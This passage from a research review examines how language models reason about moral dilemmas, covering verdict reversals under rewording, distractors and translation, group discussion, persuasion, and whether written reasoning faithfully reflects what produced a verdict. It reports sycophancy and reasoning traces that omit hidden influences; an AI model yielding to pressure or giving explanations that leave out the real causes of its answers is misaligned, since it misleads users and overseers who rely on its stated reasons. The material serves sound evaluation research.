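Survival times and contributions describe what agents did, but not how they reasoned. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) tried to measure reasoning in more than 600 simulated conversations. In each conversation, ten agents run by the same model talked for sixteen turns. An automated facilitator began with harmless topics and moved on to sexual pressure, shaming, threats of exclusion and tests of loyalty. The agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write a private monologue.

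The conversations were in English or Japanese, and the agents received one of four main types of instruction: no ethical instruction, a short list of rules, similar rules with reasons, or a description of the agent as a thoughtful and empathetic person. Fukui then calculated three scores:

- Deliberation, which Fukui bases on Kantian practical reason, counts phrases that state conditions, refer to someone's perspective or introduce alternatives.
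- Consistency, based on universalizability, is the share of pairs of difficult turns in which an agent favours the same value. If it protects people's autonomy in three turns and obeys the facilitator in a fourth, three of the six possible pairs match, so it scores 0.5.
- Recognition of others, based on Scanlon, counts references to other agents' names, circumstances and earlier statements.

The table gives the average English scores, with the Japanese ones in brackets, and Fukui's name for each profile.

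| | Deliberation | Consistency | Recognition | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.0 (7.9) | 0.30 (0.24) | 54 (54) | Output filter |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.2 (9.4) | 0.39 (0.41) | 72 (10) | Defensive repetition |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 39.2 (40.2) | 0.37 (0.27) | 123 (115) | Critical internalization |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7 (45.3) | 0.40 (0.38) | 265 (286) | Principled consistency |

The scores don't fully support the profile names. In English, Llama and Sonnet are almost equally consistent, but Fukui calls Llama repetitive and Sonnet principled because Sonnet uses more deliberative phrases. Sonnet also wrote about two and a half times as much English text as Qwen, and Qwen scored higher than Sonnet on both deliberation and recognition per thousand characters. The contrast between Qwen and GPT-4o mini is better supported because their English outputs were about equally long.

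Fukui's main conclusion is that the form of an instruction matters only for models that deliberate a lot. The evidence is an index of the gap between private thought and public behaviour. The index rises with more private monologue, more protective language and less sexual language. For Sonnet, rules with reasons produced the highest scores on this index and the description of a virtuous person produced the lowest, in both languages. GPT-4o mini and the Llama agents run in English showed no systematic pattern.

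But Llama's Japanese results do not fit this conclusion. Llama had a low deliberation score in Japanese too, yet short rules increased the index by 0.80 standard deviations compared with no instruction, and adding reasons reduced it by 0.68. Only three of the 24 planned tests remained statistically significant, all for Llama in Japanese, and they included these two effects. The planned tests did not include the contrast between Sonnet's two instructions, which is based on fifteen conversations per instruction in each language.

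Counting keywords is also a poor way to detect Kantian or contractualist reasoning. "If you refuse, we will exclude you" is a threat, even though it states a condition. An agent can raise its recognition score by naming someone while ignoring her objection, and it can carefully compare two people's complaints without naming either. An agent that always gives in to the facilitator gets a perfect consistency score, however much the situation changes. Fukui calls the measures coarse starting points and recommends replacing them with classification by a language model, checked against human judgment. Even an accurate classifier would identify only the kind of reasoning an agent wrote down.

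## Changes in verdict under rewording, distraction and persuasion

Giving a model two versions of a case and comparing its verdicts measures consistency more directly than counting phrases does. Both moral tests require consistency. Kant's test applies to the maxim of an act, so two acts with the same maxim must get the same verdict, however they are worded. Scanlon's test is based on the objections that anyone in a given position could raise, so it cannot favour one of two people in the same position. But if the maxim or the objections change, the verdict may have to change too.

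404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of the same choice worded in two ways. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One question is whether you leave the call to help, and the other is whether you stay on it instead of helping. Answering "no" to both is contradictory.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one person who campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and another who campaigns to release rightfully convicted ones. The descriptions differ by one word, but they need different answers because only the first campaign aims to free innocent people. A model that ignored small changes in wording would appear consistent on the roommate questions but fail on this pair.

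### A preference for "no" and for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people in four studies. In the first, they gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to several models, which Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen dilemmas set a moral rule against costs and benefits, for example whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, for example whether to save water in a drought.

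In the thirteen moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger bias than people did towards doing nothing over acting (omission bias). Dolan reports that they preferred inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Many deontologists think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, which could justify some preference for inaction, but a deontologist should prefer to act when doing nothing would break a moral rule.

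The pattern is harder to defend in choices about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that benefits many people. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when they only had to carry on as before. Other people may rely on what one is already doing, which can be a reason to continue, but hardly a strong enough reason to justify so large a difference.

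Cheung and colleagues then reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice meant answering "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. Most models leaned towards "no" and so reversed their advice when the wording changed. The 474 people in this study had no such leaning. The result held in a further study with 491 people and everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts. In that study, 404 Media reports, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the models' answers differed by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

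The final study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. Both were absent from the version without chatbot training and from Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. For this model at least, the biases seem to come from its chatbot training.

### What a one-word answer measures

Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined ten newer models on twenty dilemmas, using 1.35 million questions. Each dilemma offers a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. Asked "do you approve?" of breaking the rule, a model that favours doing so must answer "yes". Asked "do you oppose?", it must answer "no". The bias is

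b = p(yes) − p(no),

where p(yes) is the probability that the model favours breaking the rule when that takes a "yes", and p(no) is the probability when that takes a "no". A consistent model scores 0. A model that answers "no" to everything scores −1, because it never favours breaking the rule under the first wording and always does under the second.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it did not reason before answering. Huang also swapped the order of "yes" and "no", and attributed −0.70 of that score to the word "no" and −0.21 to a tendency to choose whichever option came last. Reasoning moved the score 0.70 towards zero.

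A score near zero can also hide a bias. GPT-5.6-Luna scored −0.08 without reasoning, which looks almost perfectly consistent. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, meaning it tended to say both that it approved of an action and that it opposed it. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this one in the original format. The affirmative bias fell to 0.22 at Luna's highest tested reasoning setting. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one bias of this kind.

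These biases mostly affect close decisions. Huang also had the models rate each option on a numerical scale. The verdict often depended on the wording when the ratings were nearly equal, but not when they clearly favoured one option. In an earlier experiment that fits this pattern, Oh and Demberg (2025, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*) relabelled the options in dilemmas about self-driving cars from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This often reversed the models' preferences, although the models remained accurate on cases with a clear answer.

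Huang then let the models state their decisions in their own words and used other models to classify the replies. The models committed to one option in about 97.5 percent of replies, and these decisions agreed closely with the numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). Many of the reversals therefore come from forcing the models to answer in one word rather than from the lack of a stable view. This makes the reversals less worrying for someone who asks for a paragraph of advice than for a company whose software approves or blocks actions based on a one-word answer. Huang also never changed the stories themselves, so we cannot tell from the results whether a model that condemns the lying borrower would also condemn the lying tenant.

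### Irrelevant stories and pictures

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added unrelated material before a moral question without changing the question itself. They chose thirty short stories and thirty photographs from psychological databases, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant items. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from a duty. A prompt might describe a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, continue with "Later", and then present a choice such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

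The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with three or four billion parameters. In clear-cut cases, putting an unpleasant story before the question reduced Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the action that follows the moral rule by more than 30 percent on average. Pleasant and neutral stories also reduced it. Measured against neutral stories, the largest average reduction for any model was only a little over 10 percent. Much of the 30 percent drop therefore comes from putting any unrelated text before the question. The drop still shows inconsistency, but it is weaker evidence that emotion sways the model.

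Emotion had a clearer influence when the models judged other people's behaviour. After an unpleasant story, Qwen3-4B's probability of calling an everyday action wrong was more than 20 percent higher than with no story and more than 15 percent higher than after a neutral one. GPT-4.1's judgements did not change significantly on these actions or on 250 longer disputes from Reddit, but unpleasant stories made it significantly less likely to follow the rule in the clear-cut cases. Photographs, which the researchers tried on two small models, had much weaker effects, and the largest drop compared with no picture was 1.14 percent.

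Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce its effect, and for two of them it made the effect larger. Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. One of Qwen3-4B's reasoning traces linked an earlier unpleasant experience to the user possibly being in a bad mood, and then to how this might influence the user's decision. This is a prediction about behaviour, and although a bad mood may make someone less likely to help an accident victim, it does not weaken the victim's claim to be helped.

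Shaw and colleagues did not give these items to people, so there is no direct human comparison, but they cite older experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

It can also be hard to decide which details are irrelevant. For example, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds vivid suffering or personal relationships to dilemmas without changing the physical consequences.

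The additions can still be relevant, because a person may owe her mother help that she does not owe a stranger. Only a theory on which those consequences are all that matters would require the same verdict every time.

### The same dilemma in six languages

Translating a case leaves its maxim unchanged. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models (2 to 70 billion parameters) in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated three benchmarks, including the MoralExceptQA cases about breaking rules, and used a fourth, UniMoral, for which other researchers had collected people's judgments separately in each language.

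On UniMoral, the models' average F1 score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores measure agreement with speakers of each language, not how often a model reverses its own verdict. A model could give the same verdict in English and Hindi and still score lower in one of them if the two groups of speakers disagreed.

The translated benchmarks are better evidence of reversals because the reference answers stay the same. If a model gets 80 of 100 cases right in English and 70 in Hindi, it must have changed at least ten verdicts. The models scored highest in English on MoralExceptQA and ETHICS, both written in English, but highest in Russian on a benchmark written in Chinese. Mistranslation could explain some of the differences, although the researchers found that the translations largely preserved the meaning.

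Some variation between languages could be legitimate, because whether jumping a queue wrongs anyone depends partly on local custom, and a user's language is a clue to which customs apply. Models that adapt to local customs should match the judgments of local speakers, but these models matched Hindi speakers' judgments worst.

The language may also affect which moral theory a model uses. Farid and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B classify the explanations that Qwen3.5-27B gave for its verdicts. Utilitarian explanations were the most common in five languages, at 38 to 56 percent, while deontological ones were the most common in Hindi, at 38 percent. A user who does not name a theory may therefore get different moral reasoning in different languages.

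### Small changes that matter morally

Schröder and colleagues tested for the opposite failure, in which a model gives the same verdict even though the case has changed. They took thirty one-sentence scenarios from earlier psychological studies and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, to alter the meaning. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded sentences from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets. The table gives some average ratings before and after the rewording.

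| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Using one's body to protect one's *partner* → *money* from falling debris | 3.12 → 0.00 | 4.00 → 3.85 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

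The beard example is especially relevant to Kant's test because the two sentences differ only in the purpose of the act. A model that rates them alike has missed part of the maxim.

Across all thirty scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. On the original sentences, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. The models' close agreement with people on familiar cases was therefore a poor guide to whether their ratings would reflect a morally important change.

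Some of the reworded sentences are very strange, such as one about a man who stops his wife from leaving earth and meeting aliens. A reader might take "shave" for a misprint of "shame", although the researchers told both people and models that odd wording was not an error. People also disagreed more about many of the reworded sentences, so their average is not always a clear standard. The models are old, and none was trained to reason before answering. The experiment would be worth repeating on current models with ordinary sentences.

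### Finding the relevant facts

Writing a maxim depends on picking out the morally relevant facts of a situation. One-sentence scenarios contain little else, but *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could find these facts among irrelevant ones.

The researchers began with twelve dilemmas from published work. The models and a group of people without philosophical training listed the relevant features of each case, explained why they mattered and reached a conclusion. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs. They judged four of the models better than the untrained people at identifying relevant features, and judged no model worse.

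The researchers then used twelve new stories that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. This time, 586 judges rated three models worse than the untrained people at identifying relevant features, and none better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest, with an estimated chance of about 41 percent that a judge would prefer its response to an untrained person's, compared with 53 percent for the published dilemmas.

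The difference is modest, and the comparison favoured people because Kilov and colleagues chose the best human response to each story but used each model's first response. Unlike the published stories, the new ones were both unfamiliar and cluttered with irrelevant details. Presenting the same new story with and without those details would show how much they matter. Professional philosophers did no better than untrained people, which could mean that the judges were not good at recognising expert answers.

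Zhu and Lazar think pessimistic conclusions from this experiment and those of Cheung and Shaw are overstated. But their own evidence comes from rubrics for the MoReBench dilemmas, and they did not add irrelevant details to the cases.

### Discussion among copies of a model

Other speakers can also change a model's verdict. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate moral dilemmas from 1 to 7. A higher rating meant greater acceptance of a harm that produces a greater benefit. Each model first rated the dilemmas alone. Then two or three copies of it discussed each dilemma for six rounds and were told to work towards a shared judgment. Each copy finished with a private reflection.

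Discussion made the models more willing to accept direct personal harm, such as pushing one person to save five. It multiplied the odds of a higher rating on these dilemmas by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch. All six models shifted in the utilitarian direction. Gemma 3 shifted the most, while GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

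Groups of people shift in the same direction as groups of models, but apparently for a different reason. Keshmirian and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human groups became more sensitive to consequences. In their own experiments, models in groups instead became less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

The copies had the same information and the facts of the case did not change. An instruction to agree could explain why they converged, but not why they converged on more harm. Perhaps the argument from numbers is easier to state and repeat. A group that moves towards sacrificing one person by repeating how many would benefit is moving away from Scanlon's original person-by-person comparison. Extra reasoning could also produce the shift without any social influence, so it would help to compare the groups with a single copy that reconsiders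 its answer for six rounds.

### Giving way and changing one's mind

A model that changes its verdict during a conversation may be right to do so, depending on whether the other speaker has offered a reason that counts under the moral test. Contractualism, for example, requires people to take objections seriously, and they may overlook an objection until somebody affected raises it.

Suppose a model applying Scanlon's original test concludes that the television station should free Jones at once. A user replies that this is wrong, repeats it three times and adds that she is a professor of ethics. She has given no new reason, so the verdict should stay the same. If she instead points out that turning off the transmitter would also cut off an emergency channel on which a patient's life depends, the model should reconsider, because the patient has a strong objection of his own. If she says that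 two million people are watching rather than one million, the verdict should stay the same, because the number of viewers would matter to a utilitarian but does not affect the result of this test.

Oh and Demberg note that training models to match users' beliefs can lead them to prefer pleasing answers to true ones, a tendency known as sycophancy. But how often users change a model's verdict cannot by itself measure sycophancy, because some of those changes are justified revisions and others are concessions to pressure.

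An experiment could separate the two by giving a model different replies to the same verdict: plain disagreement, an appeal to authority, a restatement of a fact already in the case, or a new fact that gives someone a stronger complaint. A model that never changed its verdict would respond correctly to the first three and wrongly to the last, while a model that always agreed with the user would do the reverse. The experiment should also include users who argue for opposite verdicts. If the model accepts a weak argument that Jones should wait, and an equally weak argument that he should not, it is following the user. Human participants should get the same replies, because people also defer to confident strangers, and without that comparison it would be hard to say how much deference is unusual.

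## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

Suppose a model concludes that the television station should free Jones at once, and explains this by comparing his pain with each viewer's disappointment. That comparison may have produced the verdict, or the model may have repeated the usual answer to a famous example and written a comparison to fit it.

Whether comparing complaints produces the model's verdicts or only accompanies them matters for cases that nobody has written about. If the comparison produces the verdicts, the model should also favor the person with the strongest complaint in an unfamiliar case. Otherwise, its explanation gives no reason to expect this.

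### How researchers test faithfulness

One method is to ask a model for its reasons before it decides and again afterwards. If it gives duty-based reasons first and cites costs and benefits later, at least one of the accounts is probably incomplete, but the comparison cannot show which. Matching accounts are only weak evidence that they are accurate, because a model can give the same inaccurate account twice.

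Experimenters can get firmer evidence by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as a note that a professor thinks Jones should wait, and running the question many times with and without it. Suppose the model decides against Jones in 5 of 100 runs without the note and 40 of 100 with it. The note probably accounts for about 35 of those 40 verdicts. If none of the 40 explanations mentions the professor, most of them leave out a cause of the verdict. The stated reasons may still have contributed, since the note could have tipped a close decision.

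Experimenters can also edit the reasoning itself and have the model continue from the edit. In a trace about the lying promise, they could replace "lenders would stop believing such promises" with "lenders would go on believing such promises." If the verdict changes, that step can influence it. If the model still finds a contradiction, the step may have had no effect on the verdict, or the model may have corrected the false statement, so experimenters have to read what it wrote after the edit.

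Researchers with access to a model's internals can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers, such as which moral theory a passage uses. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that it affects the model's verdict. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations, which is called steering, and see whether the verdict changes.

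### Influences that explanations leave out

Much of the evidence on hidden influences comes from exam-style questions rather than moral dilemmas. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on the next question, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to questions for models trained to reason before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39 percent.

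These results show that we cannot assume a trace is a complete record of what produced an answer. They do not show how often moral explanations omit an influence, but there are many they could omit. For example, a preference for the word "no" can decide a close moral question, and an explanation that lists only moral considerations leaves that preference out.

A newer experiment found an influence of this kind in decisions about people from different demographic groups. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, kept each dilemma and each person's identity the same, but either stated the identity as a label or left the model to infer it. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common without the label. The difference remained when models inferred the identity correctly, so mistakes about identity cannot explain it. Principles of fairness cannot explain it either,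 because any principle a model might cite applies equally to both versions. Researchers could turn the experiment into a test of faithfulness by asking the models to explain these decisions and checking whether the explanations ever mention the label.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. If a model justifies the same verdict to one user by appealing to loyalty and to another by appealing to fairness, at least one of those explanations is probably incomplete.

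### Reasons before and after a decision

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of the reasons models give before and after moral decisions. The study used 640 versions of a trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups differed in features such as age, gender, fitness, occupation and size. Models gave their reasons before deciding in one condition and after deciding in the other.

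Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into sixteen types. Eight counted as consequentialist, including saving the most lives and saving whoever will contribute most to society. The other eight counted as deontological, including treating everyone as equal, protecting the vulnerable, following the law and choosing at random. The main score was

(share of consequentialist reasons) − (share of deontological reasons),

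which runs from −1 to 1.

The average score was 0.05 when the reasons came before the decision, a nearly even split of roughly 53 percent consequentialist to 47 percent deontological. It was 0.23 when they came after, a split of about 62 to 38. Samway and colleagues describe this as a move from deontological reasoning to consequentialist explanation. They are right about the direction, but the earlier reasoning was already slightly more consequentialist than deontological.

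This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the two sets of reasons come from separate runs and often concern different decisions. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. Working out an answer is also a different task from defending one, so a model could cite different reasons in the two conditions and be accurate both times, because it had decided in different ways.

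The change in decisions is arguably the more useful finding. It suggests that reasoning before deciding affects the verdict, although something other than the moral content of the extra text may cause the effect. To test faithfulness better, researchers could have a model reason, decide and then explain its decision without seeing its earlier reasoning. They could then compare the explanation with that reasoning.

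Samway and colleagues also found that the reasons a model tended to give correlated more closely with its decisions when it gave the reasons first. They suggest that reasoning given before a decision is therefore more faithful, but acknowledge that correlation does not establish causation. One of the strongest links was between citing equality and saving the larger group. The researchers classify equality as deontological, but a utilitarian also counts everyone equally, and on that basis five lives may seem to outweigh one. A shift from "deontological" to "consequentialist" reasons can therefore be a change of wording more than a change of view.

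The same problem affects their results on training. They compared four models before and after training on people's preferences between answers. In the three larger models, the reasons became more deontological, yet the models saved the larger group more often. Greater emphasis on equality could produce both changes, even though the reasons and verdicts appear to have moved in opposite directions.

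Every model also gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and the difference was larger in more capable models. This could be good judgment, since there is no point in counting lives when the numbers are the same. But the same pattern would appear if models picked whichever reason best supported a choice they had already made.

Some of the published examples suggest that Gemini mislabelled the reasoning. In one, a model must choose whether to save five men or five homeless people. Its reasoning ends by slightly favouring the group of higher social standing, but the model then saves the homeless people. Gemini, which saw only the reasoning, labelled it as choosing at random and helping the underprivileged. Gemini's F1 score was 0.82 on a sample that people had also labelled, so its labels are usually reasonable but far from perfect.

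None of the sixteen types is a universal-law test or a comparison of individual complaints. The researchers compiled the list by reading roughly 100 responses, so it covers what models commonly wrote about trolley problems. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model that explicitly applies Kant's test uses that test to reach its verdict.

### When the explanation and the action disagree

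If a model's reasoning supports one action and the model chooses another, the stated reasoning cannot have determined the choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in more than 600 responses from thirteen models to six dilemmas. The dilemmas included a broken promise, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, and the case of Heinz, who considers stealing a drug that might save his dying wife.

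Model judges assigned each response to one of the six stages in Kohlberg's theory of moral development. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle stages social expectations and rules, and the highest abstract principles. About 86 percent of the responses fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 percent for people. The stage of the reasoning was broadly related to the chosen action, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models repeatedly combined high-stage reasoning with actions that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of lower stages. The gap between reasoning and action was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

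It is hard to tell how many of these are real contradictions, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons rather than actions. Heinz might leave the drug alone because he fears prison, which is a low-stage reason, or because he thinks everyone must respect other people's property, which is a high-stage one. The researchers also did not check the judges' classifications against human ones. It would be simpler to judge whether the argument by itself supports stealing the drug or leaving it, and then check whether the model chose that option.

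Kasat and colleagues argue that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. Part of their evidence is that each model stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas, whereas people vary. But someone who consistently applied Kant's test would also appeal to abstract principles in every dilemma, so a constant stage does not show that a model ignored the details of each case. The researchers treat their interpretation as a hypothesis that would need evidence from inside the models.

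Agreement between explanation and action would not establish faithfulness either, since an explanation written to fit a choice automatically agrees with it. For the same reason, high MoReBench scores for both the trace and the final answer would not establish it. Kasat and colleagues propose dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the action the reasoning requires. A model that follows its own argument should choose the less impressive answer.

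### Switching between theories

Huang and colleagues examined the reasoning itself instead of comparing it with the action. Their main experiment used 1,200 everyday moral scenarios from three benchmarks and tested three models: GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. A judge model rated how much each of four reasoning steps relied on each of five moral theories. The same theory ranked highest in all four steps in only about one trace in six.

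Some of this switching was common to all three models, which relied most on act utilitarianism in the third step, whatever they had used before. That step's instruction to consider the situation from multiple perspectives may have encouraged them to list the effects on everyone involved. GPT-5 then usually returned to deontology for its conclusion.

A separate experiment tested whether keeping to one theory improves the answers. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios, either in set steps or in free-form text. They could choose their own considerations or had to use one of five theories. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the benchmark's answers, with the single-theory results averaged over all five theories.

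| | Free choice of theory | One theory imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Set steps | 60.8 | 53.4 |
| Free-form text | 53.8 | 54.0 |

The required theory was dominant in about 96 percent of the models' responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that combining theories helps when the reasoning is well organised. But the benchmarks' answers are ordinary moral judgments, not the verdicts of Kant, Scanlon or Gauthier. When the five theories disagree about a scenario, a model that applied each of them perfectly would be marked wrong at least once. Lower accuracy might therefore mean that a model is following the theories closely. To find out, researchers would have to work out what each theory implies about each scenario and grade the models against that.

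Huang and colleagues also report a score that they call faithfulness, for which the judge model assessed whether each change of theory was logically justified and rated its confidence in that assessment. The score does not measure whether the steps caused the verdict. A model's reasoning could move sensibly from duty to consequences even if its answer was fixed beforehand.

Even as a measure of justified changes, the score is puzzling. It averaged only about 0.19 out of 1, and about 0.17 of that came from the roughly 17 percent of traces that never changed theory and automatically received a 1. The rest must have averaged between roughly 0.01 and 0.03, which means that the judge accepted almost none of their changes. But three trained annotators considered 94.4 percent of the changes in a sample justified. Because the judge and the annotators disagreed so much, the low score is poor evidence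 that the models' reasoning was disorganised.

### Persuasion and the original reasons

If a chain of reasons produced a verdict, an argument that does not address those reasons should not overturn it. Huang and colleagues tested this on 40 traces from Llama and Qwen, half of which kept to one theory and half of which switched between theories. They showed each model its earlier verdict and one of three messages. One message cited supposed studies showing that a different choice maximizes welfare, another cited a panel of ethicists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, and the third described the suffering of those affected. The table shows how often the models then reported changing their judgment, even slightly.

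| Message | One theory throughout | Switched theories |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about welfare | 40% | 80% |
| Appeal to experts | 95% | 100% |
| Emotional appeal | 70% | 85% |
| All three | 68.3% | 88.3% |

The ratio in the last row is 1.29. Most of the difference comes from the claim about welfare, which changed 16 of 20 switching traces but only 8 of 20 single-theory ones. The sample is small, and the significance test treated the 120 results as independent although each trace appears three times.

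The effect may also depend on which theory a trace used. In the main experiment, about a third of Llama's single-theory traces and about two fifths of Qwen's were utilitarian. A claim about welfare gives a utilitarian who believes it much more reason to reconsider than it gives a Kantian. If the verdicts changed in utilitarian traces but not in Kantian ones, the stated theory would seem to influence the verdict. Huang and colleagues do not break down the results by theory.

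The appeal to experts looks like the clearest failure, since neither Kant's test nor Scanlon's gives any weight to a panel's prestige. However, that message ended by asking how the model would revise its judgment, which implies that it should. The researchers would need to ask the same question without mentioning experts to learn how much the panel contributed.

### The missing contractarian traces

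Of the 621 traces that kept one leading theory, 286 were deontological, 197 utilitarian, 110 based on virtue ethics and 28 contractualist. None was contractarian. This may be because the models cannot reason like Gauthier, because the judge cannot recognise such reasoning, or because the models use other theories by default.

Huang and colleagues checked this by instructing the three models to use only contractarian reasoning on 90 scenarios. Contractarianism was then the leading theory overall in 94.2 percent of responses, so the models can produce this kind of reasoning and the judge can recognise it. But the models had difficulty keeping to it, and it led in only 81.4 percent of individual steps. When they had to use contractualism instead, it led in 82.7 percent of steps, compared with 97.5 percent for deontology when they had to use that.

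Llama kept to contractarianism in 97.3 percent of steps, GPT-5 in 78.3 percent and Qwen in 69.4 percent. When GPT-5 was supposed to use only contractarianism, the judge gave about a fifth of its points each to contractualism and utilitarianism. GPT-5's reasoning may have shifted to what everyone could accept or what would benefit everyone most, or the judge may not have reliably distinguished these from what self-interested bargainers would agree to.

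How often a theory appears also depends on how researchers define it. In a pilot study, contractualism was the most common label for the last step of a trace, at 35.5 percent. But the pilot's definition focused on relationships, empathy and protecting vulnerable people, which Huang and colleagues admit is closer to an ethics of care than to Scanlon. The main study defined contractualism by reasonable rejection, and few traces kept to it throughout. The figures are not directly comparable, because the pilot used different models and counted only the last step. Still, kind remarks about vulnerable people are clearly much easier to find in a trace than comparisons of complaints.

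### Reading and changing activations

Huang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama and Qwen to see whether the theories also appear inside the models. Each probe predicted how the judge had divided 100 points among the five theories at a given step. They measured error by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and actual divisions are identical. The best probe for Llama had an error of 0.123, about 22 percent lower than the 0.159 from predicting the average division for that step. For Qwen, the best probe's error was 0.137, about 17 percent lower than the 0.165 from predicting the average.

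The activations therefore contain some information about the theory in use. But the researchers recorded them at the end of each step, after the model had written it. A model that has just written a sentence about duty will have information about duty in its activations, whether or not duty influenced its verdict. Predicting the theory from activations recorded before the model begins to write would be more informative, though it would still not show that the theory determined the answer.

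The probes also did not transfer between models. A probe trained on Llama's activations predicted Qwen's theories no better than Qwen's own averages did, and vice versa. The probes therefore gave no evidence of a common internal representation of, say, Kantian reasoning, though one may exist.

Steering could in principle provide the missing evidence. Huang and colleagues calculated how activations differed between traces that kept to one theory and traces that switched, then added this difference to the activations while the models wrote new answers. With steering, the accuracy advantage of single-theory traces over switching traces grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, but fell from 1.3 points to slightly below zero in Llama. Only the steered models ran in compressed form, so compression may have caused some of the change.

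The researchers also estimated that steering could reduce switching by up to 6.7 percent in Llama and 8.9 percent in Qwen. They altered stored activations and applied the probes again without having the models write anything. They treat the figures as upper bounds and make no causal claim.

Neither experiment tested whether a theory produces a verdict. Researchers could test this more directly by pushing a model's activations towards Scanlon's theory and then increasing the number of football viewers in the transmitter-room case. If the model stopped responding to the size of the audience, and started responding again when pushed towards utilitarianism, that would be good evidence that its internal representation of the theory affects its decisions.

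### The facsimile problem

A model may also imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem in a *Nature* paper on testing moral competence. Models' training data includes most of the moral puzzles that philosophers and psychologists have published, along with the usual answers, so a good response to a familiar puzzle may show only that the model has memorized the answer.

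Whether a model's explanation is faithful is a separate question from whether the model can apply the test to new maxims. A model could copy a textbook's explanation of why the lying promise fails and reach its verdict from the copied text. Its explanation would be faithful, but the model might still fail on a maxim that no textbook discusses. Another model could handle new maxims well even though its written explanation misdescribes the internal processes that led to its verdict.

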